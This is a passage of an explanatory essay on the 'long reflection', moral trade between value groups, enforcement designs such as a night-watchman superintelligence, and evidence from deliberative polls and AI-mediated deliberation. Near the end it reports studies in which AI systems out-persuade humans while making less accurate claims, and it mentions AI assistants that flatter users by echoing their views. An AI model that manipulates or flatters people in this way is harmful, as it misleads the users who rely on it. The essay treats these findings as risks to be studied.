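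MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the idea that, if agreement is unlikely, each person should try to gain as much power as possible for her own values. Suppose someone has a billionth of the world's power, nobody will ever agree with her, and the future is on track to achieve a hundred-millionth of what it would if she ruled everything. Increasing her power a hundredfold would raise that to only about a millionth. If broad agreement is possible, they think she could do more good by spending her life making civilisation slightly more likely to survive or reflect well.

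### Trading instead of agreeing

People with different values do not need to agree if they can trade. In moral trade, each side gives up something it cares about less in return for something it cares about more, so the result is better by both sets of values. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is the most likely route to a very good future. It requires only that some people reach the correct view and act on it, and they have in mind a minority as small as one person in a million, or about 8,000 people today.

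Suppose nearby galaxies hold 10% of all resources. Group A places 90% of its value on those galaxies and 10% on everything else. Group B wants as many resources as possible and doesn't care where they are. In the table, 1 means a group gets everything it wants.

| Arrangement | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Each group gets half of the near galaxies and half of the far ones | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A takes all the near galaxies, B takes all the far ones | 0.9 | 0.9 |
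| A takes all the near galaxies and 44% of the far ones, B takes the rest | 0.94 | 0.5 |
| A takes 56% of the near galaxies, B takes everything else | 0.5 | 0.94 |

Both groups do far better if A takes the near galaxies and B takes the far ones than if they split everything equally. The last two rows show the most each group could gain by bargaining hard, since neither would accept less than the 0.5 it could have without trading.

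Group A could do well even if it were much smaller. If it started with 10% of every galaxy, it could swap its share of the far galaxies for equal resources in the near ones. It would then own all the near galaxies and rise from 0.1 to 0.9, while B would stay at 0.9. A would only have to offer B slightly more in return for B to benefit from the swap too.

Forethought gives a larger version, much like Baum and Owe's division of the universe. The majority keeps the Milky Way for a pleasant human civilisation, and a minority that wants as much happiness as possible gets every other reachable galaxy. They could make this bargain by trading claims to galaxies before anyone had left the solar system.

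A minority could also pay for others to be treated better. For example, if most people cared little about digital minds and treating them well was inexpensive, the few who did care could cover the cost.

### When there is little to trade

The trade between A and B works because they want different things. If both wanted as many galaxies as possible and didn't care where they were, any galaxy A gained would be a galaxy B lost. An equal split would give each 0.5, and no trade could make both better off.

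People who never come to agree might still gain by sharing resources. Suppose one group values only bliss and another values only wisdom. If they pooled their resources to create beings who were 80% as blissful and 80% as wise as possible, each group would get 80% of the value it could have hoped for. But this fails if the most blissful minds are incapable of wisdom. Groups that seem similar may have the least to offer each other. For example, two religions that each want to fill the universe with worship of their own god will find it harder to compromise with each other than with someone who only wants to protect forests.

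This matters most if the correct morality always favours using more resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that if one person in 1,000 were altruistic, altruists would make up about one in 100 of the people who always want more resources. Only some of those altruists would hold the correct view. If the ones who did controlled 1% of the resources and had nothing to trade, the future would be worth only about 1% of the best possible one, plus whatever good everyone else did by accident.

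### Threats, rulers and majorities

People who can bargain can also make threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She could threaten to torture millions of them unless he gave her his galaxies. If he refused, she might do it, and if he gave them up, she would use them for things he thinks worthless. Either way, he would be worse off by his own values than if he had never met her.

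Threats could do great damage even if people rarely carried them out. Suppose people spend 1% of all resources on making the world as bad as possible for those who refused to give in, and the rest on making it as good as possible. If each unit of harm counts w times as much as a unit of good, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01w. When harm and good count equally, the future is worth 0.98. When harm counts 100 times as much, it is worth −0.01, slightly worse than extinction. In a note to the series, MacAskill tentatively estimates that harm deserves 4 to 10 times the weight of good, which gives a value of 0.95 to 0.89.

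A law against threats would be hard to write, because Alice might say that she had always planned to farm animals and was offering to stop for a price. Forethought notes that existing laws ban many kinds of extortion but still allow some threats that would destroy value. People could also resolve never to pay, which would discourage threats if everyone believed them but could be disastrous if someone made a threat anyway. MacAskill and Moorhouse haven't studied the problem closely, and they note that researchers publish little about it for fear of giving people ideas.

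Concentrated power could prevent a good bargain by leaving the right people out of it. If one person in 1,000 would reach the correct view, a random group of 10 rulers has a 1% chance of including one such person, while a random group of 10,000 would almost certainly include one. Real rulers are not a random sample, and people who want power for its own sake may be less likely than others to reach the correct view.

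Democracy alone does not solve this, because a majority could ban something it doesn't care about but a minority considers the most valuable thing in the universe. For trade to work, minorities need their own resources and the freedom to use them, but a society that protected every use of resources could not forbid torture.

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill wrote that if civilisation survives, the expected value of its future is less than 1% of what it could be. He first raised his estimate to around 10% because of the case for agreement and trade, then settled on between 5% and 10% after studying it further. This figure is a personal judgement.

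A bargain about values, like one about the race for space, may be easier to strike early. Forethought suggests that people may be more willing to commit to a widely accepted way of reflecting now, while nobody knows what values they would end up with, than after they find out.

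## How could humanity organise such a deliberation, and should it?

A commitment to reflect means little unless it specifies what people must do. In *The Precipice*, Ord describes three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, where existential risk is low and stays low. It then undertakes the long reflection, and only afterwards sets about fulfilling its potential. Ord compares the first two phases to writing a constitution, but he leaves many of its terms open, including who would enforce it and how people would know when to stop reflecting.

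### When could it begin?

Keeping the total risk of catastrophe below 0.1% until the last stars burn out, in about 10^14 years, would require an average yearly risk of no more than 10^−17, which nobody could measure. A more practical condition is that the yearly risk keeps falling fast enough for the total to stay small. People would also have to keep looking for dangers they had not thought of, since nobody in 1500 could have foreseen that a solar storm might cut off the electricity.

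In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), Felix Stocker doubts that humanity can make itself safe before it deliberates. Removing the risk of nuclear war might take a world government, or one country with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, but whether to create either is the kind of question people were meant to save for the reflection. MacAskill has suggested that people might enhance their own intelligence beforehand, which raises the same problem. Stocker thinks people may later regret these steps, and that a world government would be harder to undo than environmental damage.

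Stocker is right that some momentous choices cannot wait. Ord in effect replies that safety may need less than Stocker supposes. He guesses that "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints" would protect humanity better than a politically uniform world state. A treaty on dangerous pathogens, for instance, would leave open how people should use a galaxy.

Wei Dai, in *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), has a different reason for doubting Ord's order. Dai thinks humans need more than time to think, because they have no workable moral theory, are bad at long-range strategy and don't realise how bad, care a great deal about status, and are easy to manipulate. These flaws could lead humanity to ruin its own reflection, or to end it early out of overconfidence. Dai therefore expects existential security only once people have largely corrected themselves. Ord answered that he sees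 the two proposals as parts of the same thing. The proposals still differ on the early years, since Dai's reflection would begin while humanity was still a danger to itself.

### What would people still be free to do?

Ord wrote that life and progress in most areas would continue during the deliberation, and he offered the Renaissance as a rough model, when intellectual projects ran for centuries alongside the rest of life. The constitution would therefore need to list prohibited acts rather than permitted ones. Obvious candidates are launching self-copying probes that nobody could catch and switching on a superintelligence that nobody could correct. Sending messages to aliens might also belong on the list, since they can't be taken back. It is harder to decide whether to prohibit people from altering their own minds in ways that remove any wish to alter them again.

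Hanson argues in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021) that such a list could never be short, because millions of small choices often move in the same direction and, within a few decades, add up to changes that are enormously difficult to reverse. The car, for example, reshaped cities without anyone deciding that it should, and the result would now be hard to undo. To prevent every change of this kind for centuries, an authority would have to supervise ordinary life far more closely than it would to prevent a nuclear war.

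A reader in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a discussion on the EA Forum, replies that a long reflection could allow changes that are very hard to reverse and forbid only those that are impossible to reverse in principle. The response there is that, with unlimited resources, almost nothing except extinction is irreversible. The line between the two kinds of change is therefore blurred, but some cases are still clear, since people could rebuild a city but could not recall a probe that was too far ahead for anything to catch.

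Another contributor to the thread asks whether people would accept a law that funded research on Alzheimer's disease but banned any treatment that let them live past 120. They almost certainly would not, and a constitution that depended on such a law would collapse. The best candidates for a ban are acts that are physically irreversible and that few people want for themselves in the near future. Interstellar settlement meets both conditions much better than life extension does.

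### Whom would it bind?

Ord expected people to choose whether to join the debate, although MacAskill once spoke of 10 billion people debating. Even those who ignored it would have to obey the prohibitions, and some would object. A fanatic who is sure he will never change his mind sees nothing to gain from debate. Some people think competition is a better way to settle the future than argument. Others might cooperate until the debate turned against them and then leave.

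Stocker also asks whether a long reflection would be fair to the people who live through it. Ten thousand years is about 500 generations. He quotes the Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who condemned treating living people as pillars supporting a floor for others to dance on someday. This would be a strong objection to a reflection that kept people poor, but it is weaker against a ban on leaving the solar system, which would hardly burden people now alive. Energy use could grow from today's level by 2% a year for about 1,500 years before it required the Sun's entire output.

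In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill also wants societies to experiment with different ways of living, and people to move freely between them, because migration gives some evidence about which societies are better. He suggests that international rules might stop any country from becoming populous enough to dominate the rest. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* (2022), an EA Forum post, notes that these ideas conflict. If the most attractive country had reached its population limit, it would have to turn migrants away, and the evidence would disappear. A country might also be pleasant because it lived off others, for example by having no children and relying on young people who grew up elsewhere.

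### How would it end?

The deliberation would most naturally end when people agree on what is valuable, but they may never agree. The constitution would therefore need another rule for when to stop. One suggestion is to measure how much people still change their minds when they hear new arguments, and to continue for as long as they do. This measure would be a useful warning sign but a poor way to end the deliberation automatically, because people can stop changing their minds when they grow complacent or when their AI assistants keep telling them what they already think. They can also keep changing their minds forever as fashions change.

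A vote is simpler, but its outcome depends heavily on the majority it requires. Suppose the world consists of 20 blocs that decide independently.

| Rule for ending the reflection | Chance that it ends if each bloc is 90% likely to favour ending it | Chance if each is 10% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Any one bloc can end it | almost 100% | 88% |
| 14 of the 20 must agree | 99.8% | almost 0% |
| All 20 must agree | 12% | almost 0% |

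The top row also describes a world without enforcement, where one bloc can end the reflection for everyone by launching probes. Hanson fears the outcome in the bottom row. He expects people to get used to a static world of discussion and come to think of it as ideal. If a small group could then veto any proposal to leave, the regime might never end. Repeated votes would not help if that group had decided to stay.

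A two-thirds rule avoids both problems in this example, though real blocs influence one another. The constitution would also need a fallback in case the vote fails after a final deadline. Resources might be divided by a formula fixed in advance, or the winner of an agreed election might decide. But anyone who expected to do well under the fallback would have little reason to negotiate before the deadline.

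### The enforcer's paradox

A long reflection would need an authority to stop any bloc that tried to act before the deliberation ended. An authority able to do this everywhere, for centuries, could also impose its own values, and would be the kind of power most likely to cause the lock-in that the deliberation is meant to prevent. This is the central difficulty of the long reflection. Weakening the authority would reduce that risk but make it easier for a bloc to act early.

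Stocker thinks a weak enforcer would certainly fail. If the first group to reach the stars gains more than it would by waiting, it is selfishly rational to go. Once everyone knows this, each group expects another to defect, so waiting looks even worse. He concludes that only authoritarian institutions could hold the arrangement together. His conclusion is too strong, because groups that all expect to lose from a race have reason to wait if they trust each other enough. But they would have to maintain that trust for as long as they wait. If 20 groups each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of defecting in any year, the chance of no defections would be 82% over a century, 14% over a millennium and about 1 in 500 million over 10,000 years.

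Hanson worries more about a strong enforcer. In his Overcoming Bias review, he complains that MacAskill does not consider the danger of central powers that can promote deliberation and limit competition. MacAskill recognises part of this danger when he describes a lock-in paradox, but he does not say how to keep an institution meant to prevent lock-in from causing it.

Some of Hanson's critics accept that an endless reflection would be bad but think the likely alternatives are worse. These include an AI that destroys humanity and an economy of copied minds in which competition has eliminated everything people value. Hanson disagrees about the economy of copied minds. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he predicts a society of brain emulations, most of them living near subsistence, and in the discussion thread he says he would prefer an unregulated version of that society to an eternal reflection.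 Better institutional design would not resolve this part of the dispute, because it is about what would make a future good.

Ord has meanwhile made his proposal sound much less like a regime. *For A Deep Reflection* (2026), a blog essay in favour of the idea, reports him as saying that he never meant it as an exact plan. In his reply to Dai, Ord describes the long reflection as continuing the messy process by which philosophy, politics, religion and civil society have improved morality over thousands of years. He is wary of formalising it, in case the formal process gets stuck. This answers much of what Hanson says about a frozen society, but not Stocker's point about defectors, because a messy process that tolerates everything would not stop a defector's launch.

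### Would a protected society think well?

*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that safety might make people worse at finding the truth. False beliefs can now lose a company money, if it misunderstands its customers, or lose an army a war. If a reflection removed these penalties, the ideas that spread would increasingly be those that are fun to believe, that make the believer look good, or that people are punished for doubting. The post argues that this already happens in universities, where a scholar's career depends on the opinion of colleagues. It also predicts that a society without growth would become a struggle over fixed resources, in which people use moral arguments as weapons.

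The danger is real, and it would compound. By the same arithmetic as for Bostrom's hard-working groups, a false idea that began with 1% of the population and gained on its rivals by 1% a year would reach half the population after 460 years. But competition corrects only some kinds of error. Caribbean planters who misjudged the price of sugar could go bankrupt, but being wrong about slavery didn't stop them from growing rich. Markets and wars may keep people thinking carefully, but they don't reward anyone for noticing the victims of a profitable practice.

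Stocker raises a related doubt about philosophy done in isolation. Aristotle defended slavery partly because he lived in a society that depended on it, and the thinkers of a long reflection might defend whatever their own society depended on. If people had reached safety by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AI systems, their philosophers might not admit that those systems had mattered. Stocker adds that great works may be good because events put pressure on their authors, as the Peloponnesian War did on Thucydides. This favours Ord's messy version, in which people go on governing cities and raising children while they argue.

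Stocker's last objection is that there may be no single best society to discover. He follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that genuine values can exclude one another. Athens and Sparta, for example, each had virtues that the other could not have had without ceasing to be itself. But a reflection that showed there was no single best society would still have been worthwhile, since it would give people a good reason not to fill every galaxy with the same way of life, and people with incompatible ideals could still bargain.

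### Weaker designs

MacAskill's viatopia has no separate phase for deliberation. A society can meet each of viatopia's conditions to a greater or lesser degree, so it can make progress on one before securing the others. But the conditions conflict. Reflecting for oneself includes choosing one's own sources of advice, and people may choose flatterers. Stable institutions protect good debate, but also whoever runs them. Forethought's list includes decision-making that helps people realise what they value as fully as possible, which might mean settling the stars at once if that is what most people want. The account of viatopia therefore lists the features of a good waystation but gives no way to trade one off against another.

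Giving institutions an expiry date is a more concrete way to limit an enforcer. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recommends that any major new institution should need reauthorisation after a fixed period. Its model is Intelsat, whose interim agreements date from August 1964, when the American company Comsat held about 61% of the shares and managed the satellites. Countries began negotiating permanent agreements in February 1969, and these took effect in February 1973. By then other countries had developed satellite expertise and obtained terms that limited any one member to 40% of the votes and moved management to an international body.

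So a dominant member did give up control when the temporary terms ran out. But it controlled a telephone and television network and needed other countries to connect to that network, whereas an enforcer with the only superintelligence might not need anyone else. Governments also tend to keep powers they have become used to. When the US Congress expanded surveillance in 2001, it set expiry dates for 16 of the new provisions, but made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

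In *A Night-Watchman ASI as a First Step toward a Great Future* (2025), Eric Neyman proposes an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that would serve as a powerful enforcer with few duties. Forethought's nightwatchman would travel with probes and guard distant colonies, whereas Neyman's would begin on Earth, perhaps as the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China. He assumes that researchers know how to make AI that follows its instructions.

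The system would prevent invasions, genocides and engineered pandemics, and leave ordinary crime to national police. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the system would warn Russia that the attack was bound to fail and, if necessary, destroy the weapons without hurting anyone. It would inspect or stop any rival superintelligence, and keep improving itself so that other AI systems could safely become more capable too.

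The night watchman would also block early claims to space. Neyman imagines a treaty of 1700 in which England gave the other major powers parts of Canada in exchange for all of the Milky Way except Earth. Nobody would honour that treaty now, because the governments of 1700 could not speak for later generations and had no idea what they were giving away. He thinks present governments are in the same position. If Singapore bought part of the universe and launched probes to occupy it, the night watchman would stop them.

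Neyman believes that such a limited system would not itself lock much in. Its weak point is the amendment rule, which requires a consensus of the world's major powers (the bottom row of the voting table). A single power that liked the night watchman's existing duties could block any change to them. Someone would also have to decide which countries still counted as major powers. Neyman recognises this problem and warns against naming any country in the rules, since the United States and China may matter little in a hundred years.

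A commenter on the proposal raises another difficulty. Countries now bargain knowing that they could go to war if talks fail. Once a night watchman rules out war, the bargaining depends on what happens instead when countries cannot agree. On Earth, the default could be present borders and property. Space has no owners, so the founders might have to settle the hardest question, how to divide it, at the start after all.

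| Design | What it prevents | Who enforces it | How it could become permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict long reflection | Nearly all irreversible change | A world authority | A minority vetoes its end |
| Ord's looser version | A few irreversible steps | States bound by treaties | Debate gets stuck in a bad tradition |
| Night-watchman AI | War, rival superintelligence, early claims to space | One AI system | Major powers cannot agree to amend it |
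| Expiring institution | Whatever its members choose | Its members | Members renew it out of habit or fear |

The strict version of the long reflection has the worst prospects, since it needs the most power for the longest time and gives people the most reasons to defect. A narrow ban on leaving the solar system, under an institution that lapses unless its members renew it, would protect most of what the long reflection was meant to protect and would be much easier to enforce. If the institution lapsed, however, a race to leave might begin at once, so members would need to start negotiating a replacement years before the expiry date, as Intelsat's members did.

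### What happens when people deliberate?

All these designs assume that deliberation improves people's views. Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values so far. Brown's history of abolition partly supports him, since good arguments went unused for so long. There is better evidence about ordinary people deliberating in organised settings.

In September 2019, researchers led by James Fishkin and Larry Diamond of Stanford University brought a representative sample of more than 500 American voters to a hotel in Texas for a deliberative poll called America in One Room. Over a long weekend, the voters read balanced briefing papers, talked in small groups with moderators and questioned experts. They answered the same survey before and after. A control group answered the survey without attending. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants leave before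 they could apply to live in the country legally fell from 79% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for a national minimum wage of $15 an hour fell from 83% to 59%. A year later, participants still differed from the control group in how they voted.

People's views changed a lot in four days, and members of both parties moved away from their own side's position. This does not show that they moved towards the truth, because moderate views can be wrong. In the 1780s, a weekend of civil discussion between planters and abolitionists might have ended in support for making slavery gentler rather than abolishing it.

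Ireland's Citizens' Assembly tested whether deliberation by a few could guide a whole country. From November 2016 to April 2017, 99 citizens chosen to reflect the population, chaired by a judge, spent five weekends considering the constitution's near-total ban on abortion. 64% voted that abortion should be lawful without restriction as to reasons, and most of those wanted a time limit. In May 2018, 66.4% of voters voted in a referendum to remove the ban. A later assembly recommended changes to the constitution's language on the family and on women's duties in the home, but the government put different wording to the voters, who rejected both amendments by large majorities in March 2024.

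An assembly of 99 people cannot include everyone affected, and billions of people cannot all talk to each other, but AI might help. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) built a system called the Habermas Machine and tested it with 5,734 people in Britain. Members of a small group each wrote their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and showed the group the likely winner. Members criticised this statement, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points.

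The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the result does not show that the machine could replace a skilled professional. The machine also did not check facts, and a statement can win wide support because it is vague. Many people may also choose not to take part in a deliberation that uses AI. In a 2025 survey experiment by Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch, Germans said they were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI than one run by humans, and expected it to be worse. Those who do take part may often change their views, as many people in *DeliberationBench* did.

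### Ideas that win without being true

The skill that helps an AI find common ground could also help it persuade people of whatever its owner wants. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Eloquent people have always had an advantage in debate, but they are rare and get tired, whereas an AI can talk to everybody at once.

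Better persuasion could do harm because it seems to work for false claims too. In an earlier study, published in *Science* in 2025, Hackenburg and others tested 19 language models on about 77,000 people in Britain. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, more than readers could check.

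MacAskill would discourage lying and brainwashing during the reflection, especially by people in power. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* replies that this is a very low standard. An idea can spread without anyone lying if its believers make doubters afraid to ask questions, or if scholars rerun an analysis until it gives the answer they expected.

Deliberative polls deal with persuasion by giving both sides equal time and the same briefing papers. A long reflection could do the same, and could also require anyone who used AI to argue a case to give opponents equally good AI. But equal resources help only if the truth is easier to defend than a clever falsehood. It usually is when people can check the answer, but nobody knows whether this holds for ethics.

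### Can AI do moral philosophy?

If AI could do much of the thinking, the enforcer's paradox would be less severe, because an enforcer would be needed for a much shorter time. *For A Deep Reflection* claims that AI-assisted reflection might achieve more in a few years than humans would in 1,000. Stocker considered a version of this idea in 2020. On the figures he cites, a planet-sized computer would need only a millionth of a second to repeat all the thinking humans have ever done. But he argued that people would still have to live safely through the years it took to build the computer.

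In MacAskill's scenario, 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years would do 10^14 years of thinking. A billion AI systems, each working 100 times as fast as a person, would need 1,000 years to match that, or 10 years if only 1% of the humans' time was useful. But some questions may need experience as well as thought. Learning how children turn out in a new kind of society requires waiting for them to grow up. If just 1% of the 10,000 years had to pass in real time, the reflection would last at least a century, however fast the AI systems were.

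A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* doubts that AI is capable of truly creative thought, and adds that long chains of reasoning go wrong unless people keep testing them against the world. The first objection looks weaker now that AI systems produce new mathematical proofs. The second is more serious, because a computer can check a proof line by line, and moral philosophy has no similar test. One of Dai's commenters compares reflection to factorising a huge number. A person might search for a century without finding all the factors, but he can quickly check a proposed answer by multiplying, unless a hypnotist has convinced him that a wrong answer is right. Ethics has no agreed equivalent of multiplying, so it is harder to tell whether people have discovered something or been manipulated into believing it.

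People's approval of an AI's moral advice is a poor test of its quality. In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated moral advice from GPT-4o as slightly more trustworthy and thoughtful than advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for the *New York Times*. Yet when Vanessa Cheung and colleagues tested GPT-4o and three other models the same year, most of them tended to answer "no" to moral questions regardless of wording, so they could answer "no" both when asked whether to do something and when asked whether to refrain from it. Newer models may not have this bias, but the results still show that a system can impress readers while failing a basic test of consistency.

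A consistent system could also be consistently wrong. Lyu and colleagues built two chatbots on opposite moral theories, and each drew its users towards its own theory. One of Dai's commenters points out that if most people relied on a few similar models, society would lose some of the variety of viewpoints that helps people notice each other's mistakes. The commenter also suggests treating it as an alarm if people come to want something that nearly everyone in 2026 would hate, but concedes that such a rule in earlier civilisations might have kept wives obedient to their husbands forever. The alarm would be safer if it forced people to reconsider than if it overruled them.

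A harder test would be to train a model only on texts from before 1700, give it plenty of time to reason, and see whether it came to condemn slavery everywhere. Researchers would have to remove the few early writings that came close to that conclusion, or the model might repeat them. A success would show that an AI can reason its way out of an error that nearly everyone around it shares. But the researchers would be judging its answer by present-day standards, so they could not tell whether it would also notice the errors in those standards.
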